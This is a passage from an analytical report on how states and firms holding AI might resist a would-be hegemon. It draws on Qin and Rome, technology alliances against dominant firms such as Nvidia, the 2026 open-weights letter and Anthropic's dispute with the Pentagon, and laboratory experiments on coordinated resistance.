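| 192–188 | Seleucid empire | Macedon helped Rome, and the Aetolians, unhappy with their earlier reward, fought for Antiochus |
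| 171–168 | Macedon | The Seleucids and Egypt spent much of the war fighting each other |
| 149–146 | Carthage | Carthage's neighbour Numidia had already worn it down with Rome's tolerance |

Rome also made itself look less dangerous than it was. After defeating Philip it declared the Greeks free, and in 194 BCE it withdrew all its troops. It left again after defeating Antiochus and gave most of the land he lost to Pergamum and Rhodes. This looked like the behaviour of a sea power that wants influence rather than territory. But each war removed a state that could have led the resistance. After 168 Rome broke Macedon into four republics and humiliated Rhodes, which had tried to mediate. In 146 it destroyed both Carthage and the Greek city of Corinth.

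### Why the nearer threat came first

A neighbour can attack next month, while a distant power must first cross a sea or defeat the states in between. Suppose Pergamum in 201 BCE thought it had a 40 per cent chance of losing its independence to Philip and a 10 per cent chance of losing it to Rome. If inviting Rome cut the risk from Philip to 5 per cent and raised the risk from Rome to 30 per cent, the total would fall from 50 to 35 per cent. Pergamum would be right to send envoys to Rome even though it saw the danger from Rome.

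Pergamum did well. It gained a large territory in 188 and remained a kingdom until its last king left it to Rome in his will in 133. Inviting Rome in made Pergamum safer, but it also made Rome more dangerous to everyone else in the region. Zhao made a similar choice when it let Qin attack Chu, but Qin defeated Zhao itself at Changping only nineteen years later.

Zhao and Qi could also take land from smaller neighbours, whereas they could expect heavy losses and little land from fighting Qin. So the states failed to unite out of greed as well as fear, and a clearer view of Qin's intentions would have changed only part of their calculation.

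### Comparing the two

| | Qin | Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudged threat | The others crushed Qi while Qin caught up | Greek states feared Macedon and the Seleucids more |
| Side payments | Promises of land, and bribes to ministers | Land taken from defeated enemies, and relief from war payments |
| Internal reform | Conscription, direct taxes and appointed officials | Citizenship and treaties that supplied soldiers |
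| Treatment of the conquered | Made their land into counties under its own officials | Left most local governments in place |
| Time | 135 years from the first reforms to the last conquest | 118 years from the first war with Carthage to its destruction |

Both internal systems let the conqueror use the gains from one victory to help win the next. Hui considers this the main difference from early modern Europe, where France and the Habsburgs hired mercenaries, borrowed heavily and sold public offices. They won wars but could not profit from them. Even Napoleon relied on allies, who could change sides, for half of the 600,000 men he took to Russia in 1812. Qin sent 600,000 men from its own population against Chu, although France alone probably had more people than all seven Chinese states together.

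The sociologist Dingxin Zhao has objected that early Chinese rulers often weakened themselves too. Another problem with Hui's explanation is that it's easy to call a reform strengthening once the reformer has won. Some writers instead attribute China's unification to a common culture that made conquest easier to accept. But Pines finds in *Serving All-under-Heaven* that the Warring States were growing further apart politically and culturally before Qin united them, much as European states did later.

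Historians disagree about whether Rome was unusually aggressive. William Harris argued in 1979 that Roman nobles needed military glory for their careers, so the city went to war almost every year. Eckstein replies that Rome's rivals were just as warlike and that Rome stood out for its skill in managing allies and absorbing outsiders. If Harris is right, the Greeks ignored obvious evidence about Rome's intentions, but on Eckstein's account Rome's past wars gave them less reason to single it out.

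The sources make these disputes hard to settle. Sima Qian served the Han dynasty, which had replaced Qin and benefited from Qin's reputation for cruelty. Qin had burned the other states' chronicles, so Sima Qian had to rely heavily on Qin's own. He describes the diplomat Su Qin uniting all six states against Qin in the 330s, but letters found in a tomb in 1973 suggest that Su Qin worked decades later as a secret agent for Yan, trying to ruin Qi. Sima Qian also gives about 400,000 dead for Changping, and historians cited by Weapons and Warfare disagree about whether that is credible. Qin rewarded its soldiers according to the number of enemies they killed, which gave them a reason to exaggerate.

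Stories of bribed ministers suited writers who wanted to blame defeat on traitors or show how clever diplomats could be. If these stories are exaggerated, Qin's army mattered more and its bribes less. Polybius is the best source for Rome, but he came there as a hostage and befriended the family whose generals had defeated Hannibal and Macedon. No Carthaginian history of the wars survives. The order of the main wars and alliances is much more certain than the motives behind them.

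Both cases also ended in conquest, but divisions among rivals make domination possible, not certain. Napoleon's enemies were divided too and still won. Qin's rivals failed mostly because their coalitions rarely formed and never held. They had time to respond, since Qin needed another 63 years to conquer them after it had become the obvious threat. Rome's rivals did not lose for lack of time either.

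### What might carry over to AI holders

For AI holders, nearness would depend less on geography than on competition and dependence. Two middle powers whose developers want the same customers may worry more about each other than about a much stronger foreign supplier. A government that fears a neighbour's cyberattacks may invite that supplier to run its defences, as Pergamum invited Rome. This might be a sensible choice for the government, but each invitation would make the supplier stronger.

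A would-be hegemon could use threats and bribes much as Qin did. Rome's way of absorbing other states may apply to AI better than Qin's, since an AI supplier can leave a customer country's government in place while drawing on that country's data, engineers and computing power.

Conquest of land and people carries over less well to AI. A captured farm still produced grain for its new ruler, but a captured data centre may be useless without electricity, spare parts and passwords, and its owners can erase the models before they lose it. A defeated state needed many years to replace dead soldiers, whereas a holder with a backup and some chips can restore a model quickly.

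Other differences favour the would-be hegemon. Qin and Rome needed millions of people to farm, pay taxes and fight, and those people could refuse. Revolts over forced labour and taxes brought down the Qin dynasty in 206 BCE, fifteen years after its victory, though the Han dynasty soon rebuilt the empire on Qin's administrative model. Rome's Italian allies rebelled in 91 BCE and won citizenship. A ruler whose AI systems did most of the work and fighting would depend much less on its subjects. It could also expand without waiting for armies to march or new provinces to settle, so its rivals might have far less than Qin's 63 years to correct a mistake.

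## Industry cases: alliances against dominant technology firms

Technology firms have repeatedly formed alliances against stronger rivals since the 1980s. They can try again after a failure because they usually lose only sales, whereas the states that failed to combine against Qin or Rome lost their independence. Technology alliances are also easier to follow than ancient ones because companies announce what they have joined and analysts track market shares.

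### Why firms pay for shared software

A firm that helps write free software usually sells something that goes with it. Two products are *complements* if people buy more of one when the other gets cheaper, as with servers and their operating systems. The programmer Joel Spolsky argued in *Strategy Letter V* (2002) that smart companies therefore try to make the complements of their products cheap.

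Suppose a buyer will pay up to 1,000 for a working server. If a dominant supplier charges 300 for the operating system, the server maker can charge at most 700 for the hardware. A free operating system raises that limit to 1,000, although competition will force server makers to pass most of the difference on to buyers. A maker that sells a million servers a year and keeps just 50 of the 300 per server gains 50 million. If a shared operating system costs 30 million a year to develop, this maker would pay for all of it, like the holder in Olson's model that gains 70 from resistance. A maker that sells 100,000 servers gains only 5 million and would rather free ride.

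A cheap complement is only partly a selective incentive, since server makers that contribute nothing can install the free software too. But contributors, unlike firms that stay out, can make sure that it runs well on their own machines, and their engineers learn it well enough to sell support.

### Five alliances

| Alliance | Target | Who paid | Members' private gain | What held or broke it | Change in the market |
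|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Software Foundation, 1988 | AT&T and Sun, which were merging the main versions of Unix | Seven computer makers, including IBM, DEC and Hewlett-Packard | A Unix that no competitor controlled | Members kept selling their own versions | Little |
| ACE, 1991 | Intel's processors and Sun's workstations | MIPS, Compaq, Microsoft, DEC and others | An alternative to Intel, and more machines that could run Microsoft's software | Compaq left, and DEC launched its own chip | Almost none |
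| Symbian, 1998 | Microsoft's software for mobile devices | Psion, Nokia, Ericsson and Motorola, later joined by others | A phone system free of Microsoft's terms | Nokia came to dominate it | About two-thirds of smartphones in 2007, about 1 per cent by late 2012 |
| Corporate funding of Linux, from about 2000 | Microsoft's Windows and Sun's Unix | IBM, Intel, Hewlett-Packard, Red Hat and others | Sales of computers, chips and support | A licence that keeps the code shared | Linux came to run most servers but few desktop computers |
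| Open Handset Alliance, 2007 | Symbian, Microsoft and Apple | Mostly Google | A free system for phone makers, and searches for Google | Google's control of the apps that customers wanted | About four-fifths of smartphones by 2013 |

AT&T owned Unix, and in 1988 it agreed to buy up to a fifth of Sun, a fast-growing maker of workstations. Other computer makers feared that Sun would get each new version of Unix before they did, so they set up the Open Software Foundation. AT&T and Sun responded by forming their own alliance, Unix International. The political scientist Robert Axelrod and colleagues used this split in *Coalition Formation in Standard-Setting Alliances* (1995) to illustrate a model in which a firm prefers a large alliance but dislikes sharing it with close rivals. Many of the foundation's members were close rivals. It produced some widely used components, but DEC was the only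 major Unix vendor to adopt its complete operating system. Like Zhao and Qi, the two camps spent years focused on each other while a more distant rival, Microsoft, grew. They merged in 1994, after Microsoft had brought out Windows NT, which threatened both.

ACE (the Advanced Computing Environment) planned a new standard computer based on processors from MIPS, a small chip designer. It grew to about eighty members but depended on a few of them. Compaq, a leading PC maker, had a bad year, replaced its chief executive and withdrew in 1992. DEC brought out its own Alpha processor in the same year. Then Silicon Graphics, which made workstations, bought MIPS, so the remaining members would have had to rely on a competitor for their chips. Meanwhile, Intel kept selling faster processors that ran the programs people already owned.

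Symbian succeeded, but most of the benefit went to one member, Nokia, which made most of the phones and held almost half the company by 2004. The others had little reason to improve software that mainly helped their strongest competitor, and Motorola had already sold its stake and brought out a phone that ran Microsoft's system. Nokia bought out the remaining owners in 2008 and opened the code, but Apple's iPhone and Google's Android were already drawing customers away. In 2011 Nokia switched to Microsoft's system, though Symbian's founders had wanted to keep Microsoft out.

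Linux lasted longer, partly because its backers could profit from complementary products. IBM promised to spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001 and said a year later that it had earned most of it back through sales of computers and software. The licence also requires anyone who distributes a modified version of Linux to offer its source code on the same terms, so a company cannot take the common work private. And because thousands of contributors hold the copyright, a dominant firm cannot break the alliance by buying the owner, as Silicon Graphics bought MIPS. However, Linux took much of its business from Sun and other sellers of Unix. Windows remained dominant on desktop computers, and Microsoft now contributes to Linux.

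Google started the Open Handset Alliance with 33 other companies and paid for most of Android, because it earned money whenever people searched on a phone. Phone makers got Android free, but Google kept its app store, maps and other popular apps proprietary. To get those apps, a phone maker had to promise not to sell phones with incompatible versions of Android. The phone makers had escaped one dominant supplier but helped Google become another. In 2012 Acer cancelled the launch of a phone that used a system from the Chinese company Alibaba after Google objected. The promise worked much like the exclusive contracts that Rasmusen and colleagues modelled. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion over this and related practices, and a court later reduced the fine slightly.

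The alliances that changed their markets had at least one member that earned enough elsewhere, or from its own share of the market, to keep funding the work. In the two that failed, the members sold competing machines and each kept its own product in reserve. This fits Olson's argument, but the main funder can take over afterwards, as Nokia and Google did. Linux avoided this through rules its founder chose before any large company joined.

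These five cases cannot show how often such alliances succeed, because successes are easier to remember. People still use Linux and Android, while dozens of consortia published a standard, disbanded and were forgotten. Even the failures here are well known only because their members were famous. Courts also make resistance safer for firms than for states such as Qi, which had nobody to appeal to. American and European authorities have taken action against Microsoft, Intel and Google for their treatment of rivals. A company that loses a market can also sell its assets and start again.

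### Alliances against Nvidia

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train and run AI, with at least 80 per cent of the market by most estimates for 2024 and 2025. Customers who switch to another company's chips also have to replace two other Nvidia products, which helps to keep them loyal. One is CUDA, the software that programmers use to run calculations on Nvidia's chips. The other is NVLink, a fast interconnect that lets many chips work together almost as one.

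Intel, Google Cloud, Arm, Qualcomm, Samsung and others launched the UXL Foundation in 2023 to build an open alternative to Nvidia's CUDA, mostly from code Intel had written. Popular AI software uses one of its libraries to help it run on ordinary processors. But AMD, Nvidia's closest competitor in AI chips, continued to develop its own software, ROCm, and most programmers who train large models on Nvidia's chips still rely on CUDA.

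UALink, which competes with Nvidia's NVLink, has a stronger membership. AMD, Intel, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Cisco, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Broadcom announced it in May 2024. Broadcom, which sells the chips inside network switches, was absent when the group became a formal consortium that October, and then promoted its own design based on Ethernet. UALink published its first full specification in April 2025, for systems of up to 1,024 AI chips. Nvidia was by then already selling racks of 72 chips joined by NVLink. AMD designed its Helios racks, planned for 2026, to send UALink traffic over Ethernet switches because dedicated UALink switches would not be ready.

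Nvidia did not wait for UALink's products. In May 2025 it announced NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies connect their own processors to NVLink, provided that the system also contains Nvidia chips. Several members of UALink's board accepted this or another offer within months:

| Member of UALink's board | Arrangement with Nvidia in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Astera Labs | Partner in NVLink Fusion from the start |
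| Synopsys | Partner in NVLink Fusion from the start, and a $2 billion investment from Nvidia in December |
| Intel | A $5 billion investment from Nvidia, with joint work on processors that use NVLink |
| Amazon Web Services | A plan to support NVLink Fusion in its future Trainium4 chip |

These deals resemble side payments but are better described as hedging, because the publicly announced terms did not require anyone to leave UALink and each company had ordinary commercial reasons to accept. They can still weaken the alliance, because a member that already has access to NVLink gains less if UALink succeeds. Intel matters most here, since it helped found both groups and supplied most of UXL's code.

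The AI Alliance targets developers of closed models. IBM and Meta launched it in December 2023 with about fifty companies, universities and other organisations, and its membership later passed 140. It has produced datasets, evaluation tools and guidance, which cost little to share, but it has not paid for a joint frontier model, which would cost much more.

These groups have shown little sign so far of reducing Nvidia's share. Nvidia has faced a more serious challenge from Google, a rich rival that designs its own AI chips with help from suppliers. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of these chips. Google's chips have been more useful to Nvidia's customers than a common specification backed by many firms.

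### The open letter of July 2026

Many companies that had opposed Nvidia on hardware joined it in July 2026 to defend open-weight models. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a much lower price. Axios reported that the Trump administration was weighing measures including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of copying American models through distillation.

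On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published a letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which urged the government to avoid premature restrictions on open models. The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir, IBM and Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the leading sellers of closed models, were missing.

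The letter argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology with a few providers. It admits that developers cannot recall released weights, but argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. It also asks the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power and to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying.

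Support for the letter grew quickly. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two developers as jointly opposed to advocates of open models. By 25 July OpenAI had signed the letter, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. Google joined the same weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories on 2 August, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) put the number above 270 a day later.

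Amodei replied on 27 July in a post published by Anthropic. He rejected a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop criminals or prevent an authoritarian government from building powerful AI in secret. He instead proposed three measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and testing all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

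Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but not that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that in biology an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to deploy. AI Central, a commentary site, points out that his proposals also suit Anthropic commercially, because limits on chips and distillation protect what it has spent on training. The proposals could still be right, and the signatories had commercial interests too.

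Most of the signatories gave up little by signing, because the letter commits nobody to release a model, share computing power or spend money. Nvidia sells more chips if many organisations run their own models, and cloud companies rent out the machines. Models complement what these companies sell, and open weights make models cheap. Start-ups wanted a cheaper alternative to closed models, and AI Central reports that 179 of them had sent the White House their own letter two days earlier.

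OpenAI and Google gave up a little more, since they weakened the case for restricting cheaper competitors. But they kept selling closed models, and signing spared them the criticism that Anthropic received. Because joining required so little, the list's growth from 25 to 270 names in ten days is almost no evidence of how many signatories would accept a loss to resist a dominant firm, even though it may look like the cascades in Granovetter's model. A promise to publish weights, or to keep paying for a shared model for five years, would be much better evidence.

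The letter was also a request to the government rather than an attempt to stop a would-be hegemon. If it helps keep open-weight models legal, more holders will have AI that no supplier can switch off. Those holders would still need chips, which most would buy from Nvidia or rent from another signatory.

Nvidia then confirmed, in September 2026, that it was buying the model-sharing platform Hugging Face for $12.93bn, and promised to leave it open (The Next Web, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*). Nvidia has a good reason to keep this promise, because free models increase demand for its chips. But it also has a reason to make models on the platform easiest to run on its own hardware, as Google favoured its own apps on Android. Competing chipmakers such as AMD and Intel, which also signed the letter, would then depend on their main rival to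 reach developers. Because anyone can copy open weights, developers could move their models elsewhere more easily than phone makers could give up Google's app store, but users would have to move too.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, signing in support of Anthropic was riskier because the opponent was a government that could punish the company's supporters. Anthropic's contract, worth up to $200 million, did not allow the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and forbid military contractors from doing business with it.

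Other companies mostly supported Anthropic indirectly. Trade groups whose members include Google and Apple asked Trump to reconsider (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Groups Urge Trump to Drop Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Label*, 2026). After Anthropic sued on 9 March, employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief supporting it. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) counted more than thirty, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) counted nearly fifty and noted that the employees were acting in a personal capacity. Former military leaders, civil-liberties groups and a union of government employees also supported the company.

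Microsoft went further and filed a brief under its own name. It openly stated its interest in the case, which was that it had built Anthropic's technology into products it sold to the Pentagon and would have to rebuild them at once. Microsoft (2026) also told the court that AI should not be used to conduct domestic mass surveillance or to let machines start a war on their own. But it asked only for a pause and a negotiated settlement, and it stressed its support for the military. Filing the brief was riskier than signing the July letter, but a much smaller step than refusing to work for the Pentagon.

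None of the large companies refused. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to use AI from Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX, Reflection and Oracle on its classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, as saying it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". From the Pentagon's side, the agreements were a sensible way to depend less on a single supplier.

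For the companies, the situation resembles models of divide and rule in which each member's cooperation can be bought for little. With eight suppliers available, each could expect the Pentagon to manage without it, so refusing would have lost the business and changed nothing. Anthropic's exclusion also benefited its competitors without anyone having to bribe them. It is unclear how much the companies conceded to get the business. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) criticizes the Pentagon for releasing no meaningful information about contractual limits on misuse, so some of the eight may have obtained protections similar to those Anthropic wanted.

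A joint refusal might also have been illegal. In 1990 the US Supreme Court held that lawyers in Washington had broken competition law when they jointly refused to defend poor clients until the city raised their fees. Courts might treat a boycott over surveillance differently from one over pay, but a company's lawyers would have good reason to advise against joining one.

Anthropic did better in court, at least at first. Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled on 27 August that the designation was illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that her evidence included a message in which Michael told Amodei, the day after the Pentagon finalised the designation, that the two sides were "very close" on contract terms. It also included the government's later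 discussions about using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

But the Pentagon had also excluded Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that decision by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains why the results differed. The law in Judge Lin's case requires the supplier to have a bad motive. The appeals court read the second law as requiring only a reasonable fear that the product might fail when the military needed it, and found that Claude's built-in restrictions justified that fear.

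The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, with support from former national-security officials and Catholic theologians. It warned that other American companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Varona's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to hear the case, since it had reversed rulings in the government's favour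 in three major cases since 2018.

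## Laboratory experiments with people

Other companies might have reacted differently to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic if they could have agreed on a response in private, or if the Pentagon had been unable to see who refused. Nobody can rerun the dispute to find out, but economists can change one such condition at a time in a laboratory, where they pay people according to how well they do in a simplified version of the problem.

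### A leader who exploits one of two people

Cason and Mui (2007), in *Communication and Coordination in the Laboratory Collective Resistance Game*, based their experiment on Weingast's model of a ruler and two groups of citizens. A leader can leave two responders alone, take from both, or take from one and give the other a share. The responders then decide separately whether to object, which costs each objector 1 point. The leader fails only if both object. When the leader picks one victim, the points are:

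| What happens | Leader | Victim | Beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody objects | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Only the victim objects | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Only the beneficiary objects | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Both object | 0 | 7 | 7 |

If the leader takes nothing and nobody objects, the leader gets 6 and each responder gets 8. A selfish beneficiary never helps, because it gets 9 by staying quiet and at most 8 by helping, so the victim has no reason to object. If everyone is selfish, talking beforehand should change nothing, since a beneficiary would not keep a promise to help.

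Communication helped the responders. When people could not communicate, leaders left both responders alone only 7 per cent of the time. This rose to between 25 and 37 per cent when responders could tell each other what they intended to do, depending on whether they did so before or after the leader's decision.

Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, added groups that stayed together for several rounds. Including earlier data, the study covered 522 students at an American and an Australian university, most of whom earned US$25 to $40 or A$30 to $60. In the versions with communication, each responder privately sent the other a non-binding message about whether he or she would object. The following rates exclude the first 20 rounds, when people were still learning the game.

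| How long groups stayed together | Both objected, without talk | Both objected, with talk | Leader exploited someone, without talk | Leader exploited someone, with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 7% | 15% | 93% | 75% |
| 8 rounds | 8% | 16% | 80% | 60% |
| A random number, 8 on average | 10% | 27% | 88% | 53% |
| 50 rounds | 14% | 22% | 67% | 44% |

The first two columns of results count only rounds in which the leader exploited a single victim. They understate how well resistance worked. Leaders who met resistance early often stopped exploiting people, so in most of the later rounds counted, resistance failed.

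Talk reduced exploitation in every version, but leaders still exploited someone 44 per cent of the time in the version with the least exploitation. The rate also varied a lot between sessions, ranging from 10 to 94 per cent across the six that combined talk with 50-round groups.

### Whose promise matters

The beneficiary's message mattered far more than the victim's. Adding up the four versions with communication gives these results:

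| Who promised to object | Cases | Both then objected |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 461 | 0% |
| Only the victim | 1,107 | 2% |
| Only the beneficiary | 173 | 19% |
| Both | 571 | 59% |

A victim's promise to object reveals little, since any victim would like help. If an AI supplier cut off one government and gave its computing time to another, potential allies would learn much more from a statement by the second government than from a protest by the first. But in the laboratory, even when both responders promised to object, joint resistance failed in about 40% of cases.

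Cason and Mui explain the effect of talk by assuming that some people dislike exploitation enough to pay to stop it. A beneficiary who feels this way can use a message to tell the victim so before the victim takes a risk. A selfish beneficiary has no reason to imitate her, because he wants the exploitation to continue.

This explanation may not apply to every coalition, because free riders have a reason to make false promises. The experiment largely avoids this problem because resistance fails unless both people object. Non-binding promises would probably be less reliable in a coalition that needs only 40 of 70 holders.

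People can trust each other's messages more easily when everyone wants the same outcome. Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, studied games with several equilibria, one of which was best for everybody. Non-binding messages helped players reach that equilibrium, roughly as theory predicts. Surprisingly, messages in Cason and Mui's experiments also helped when one of the two people had to give something up.

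### Punishing whoever helps

Weingast expected repeated dealings to protect citizens because each group could help the other in turn, but repetition also lets the leader punish anyone who helps. Cason and Mui looked at eight-round games in which the leader exploited someone in at least six rounds. In 22 of these games, the beneficiary objected in the first round, and in 18 of the 22 the leader exploited that person next.

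One version of the experiment tested whether fear of this punishment kept people from objecting. The responders' labels changed at random every round, so the leader could see that a beneficiary had objected but could not identify that person in the next round. Beneficiaries then objected 30 per cent of the time instead of 13 per cent, and joint resistance rose from 8 to 25 per cent. Hiding beneficiaries' identities raised joint resistance more than allowing talk did in the same eight-round games.

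Leaders also learned not to exploit both responders at once. When they tried this in the first ten rounds, both responders objected 69 per cent of the time. In later rounds, more than 95 per cent of exploitation targeted only one responder.

A leader who can read the responders' messages also has an advantage. In the 2007 experiments, Cason and Mui found that such leaders used the messages to decide whom to target, and that responders wrote different messages when they knew the leader could see them. AI holders that plan resistance over a would-be hegemon's own email or AI services would risk being targeted in the same way. They could move their discussions elsewhere, but a supplier would still see who cancelled its services.

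### Buying a signature

Models of divide and rule predict that a buyer can break a coalition very cheaply by approaching its members one at a time. *Naked exclusion in the lab* (Boone, Müller and Suetens, 2011) tested this with 198 students in Copenhagen, who played 20 rounds and earned about €19 each. A seller offers two buyers money to sign exclusive contracts, and a single signature is enough to keep a cheaper rival out of the market. Exclusion is worth 450 points to the seller before it pays for signatures and costs each buyer 335, so the seller can afford to compensate one buyer fully but not both.

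| How the seller made its offers | Predicted exclusion | Actual exclusion | Average paid when exclusion succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same offer to both at once | Anywhere from 0 to 100% | 53% | 286 |
| Different offers, both at once | 100% | 59% | 254 |
| One buyer after the other, first offer public | 100% | 81% | 248 |
| One buyer after the other, first offer secret | 100% | 74% | 261 |

Approaching buyers in turn made exclusion more likely, but it cost sellers far more than theory predicts. In theory, the first buyer should sign for 0 or 1 point, because the seller could otherwise pay the second buyer enough to sign. But first buyers turned down almost every offer of 35 points or less. Sellers offered them more than 180 points on average, and only a little over half of first buyers accepted.

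Boone and colleagues compare this with the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept the offer or reject it, leaving both with nothing. People often reject small shares in that game too. The model was more accurate about the second buyer. Once the first had signed, sellers offered the second about 5 points on average, even though both buyers lost the same amount from exclusion.

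A refusal by the first buyer also did more good than the model predicts. The seller could still have won by offering the second buyer more than 335, but in over a third of these cases it offered less. Second buyers rejected more than a quarter of the offers above 335, although accepting would have left them slightly better off. So Canada, in the earlier example of three countries, might be right to refuse a small payment even if the would-be hegemon could afford to buy Japan and South Korea instead.

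Past success may make a group harder to divide. In an earlier set of sessions, people first played the version with equal offers, in which exclusion often fails. When the seller then approached buyers one at a time, exclusion became more likely only if the first offer was secret. Boone and colleagues suggest that buyers who had done well together expected to do well again. If they are right, an easy joint project, such as sharing reports of software flaws, might help a coalition of AI holders resist later attempts to split it.

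### When buyers can talk

The buyers in Copenhagen could not communicate. Landeo and Spier tested the effect of communication in a 2009 experiment in which a seller made simultaneous offers to two buyers. When the seller had to make both buyers the same offer, communication reduced exclusion of the seller's rival and led the seller to offer more. When the seller could make different offers, communication led it to make one generous offer and one low offer more often, and it excluded the rival more often than a seller who had to make equal offers.

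Talking helps two buyers who would both gain by refusing to sign, but it helps them much less if the seller pays one of them enough to prefer signing. A coalition that wants its members to consult each other should therefore also try to stop the would-be hegemon from offering them different terms. Governments could use competition law to make a firm offer its buyers the same terms, but nobody could impose this on a powerful state.

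The evidence on secrecy is mixed. Landeo and Spier reported in the working-paper version of their study that secret offers made it harder for the seller to exclude its rival profitably. Boone and colleagues found no significant effect from hiding the size of the first offer, but their second buyer still knew whether the first had signed, and that knowledge is what lets the seller buy the second signature cheaply.

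Buyers also responded to who made the offer. *Exclusionary Vertical Restraints and Antitrust* (Landeo 2015) describes a comparison in which exclusion was more common when offers came from a human seller than when the same pattern of offers came from a computer. This may be because people feel they should repay a generous offer. Buyers' responses to people could also help a seller's rival. Landeo and Spier (2012), in *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure*, added a fourth person who would earn money only if both buyers refused. The buyers coordinated better on refusing when this potential rival could send them messages. A new AI developer might therefore weaken the effect of a dominant supplier's offers by talking to potential customers before they sign.

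### Larger groups

Experiments with groups of two cannot show whether resistance gets harder as numbers grow. Smith (2011), in *An experimental study of exclusive contracts*, varied the number of buyers and found no significant effect on exclusion. Exclusion was less common when the seller had to sign up a larger share of the buyers, and also when buyers could talk to each other. If 40 of 70 holders must resist, a would-be hegemon needs 31 to stand aside, but if 15 are enough, it needs 56. Smith's results suggest that designing resistance to require fewer members would help a coalition more than limiting its size.

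Her finding fits the earlier experiments in which groups of up to 100 people still supplied a collective good. But the sellers in her experiment had to make every buyer the same offer, so she did not test whether large groups are easier to divide with unequal payments.

Talking can also help a group decide who contributes. In an experiment by Zhang, groups competed with each other, and each needed enough contributions from its members to reach a threshold. Members who could talk to each other agreed on how much to contribute and took turns contributing. Among AI holders, taking turns could settle who pays for a yearly expense, such as testing new models, but not who bears the burden of a single confrontation.

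### From students to states

Students in a laboratory risk very little. At typical American earnings, the two points that a beneficiary gave up by joining successful resistance were worth roughly 20 cents. Students deciding whether to join a real protest, as in a field experiment in Hong Kong, have more to lose. Fewer beneficiaries would probably help a victim if it meant losing access to the best AI systems for a year. Higher stakes would also give victims more reason to resist, but in Cason and Mui's experiments victims were already much more willing to object than beneficiaries were.

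The participants also decided only for themselves. A minister who turns down a side payment gives up public money, and may lose office if the economy suffers. The minister might also care more about the country's reputation than an anonymous student cares about their own. These differences could make governments either more or less willing than students to help each other.

In most of these experiments, the potential resisters were equally strong and knew exactly what each outcome would pay. AI holders differ greatly in strength, and some might stop a would-be hegemon with little help. Resistance could therefore be easier to start, since a few large holders can talk to each other more easily than seventy small ones, but the would-be hegemon would also know whom to buy off or punish first.

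The most important difference is that the leader in Cason and Mui's experiments can't use points taken in one round to win the next. Two responders who fail to resist lose a few points and face the same odds again. A would-be hegemon could use what it gained from one holder against the others. If it became too strong for any coalition after ten rounds, responders who needed twenty rounds to learn to trust each other could no longer stop it.

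## Trials of AI as negotiator, verifier and player

Holders that face a fast-growing AI leader may not have long to learn to trust each other. AI systems could save time by finding terms every coalition member accepts, making their promises binding, and checking that members keep them.

### Finding terms

The best-known trial of AI mediation is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted several group statements, a second model predicted how each person would rank them, and a voting rule picked the winner. The participants then criticised the statement and the system revised it. The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.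 But participants lost nothing by endorsing a statement, whereas ten governments that had to split a bill of 60 would each have a reason to exaggerate their costs.

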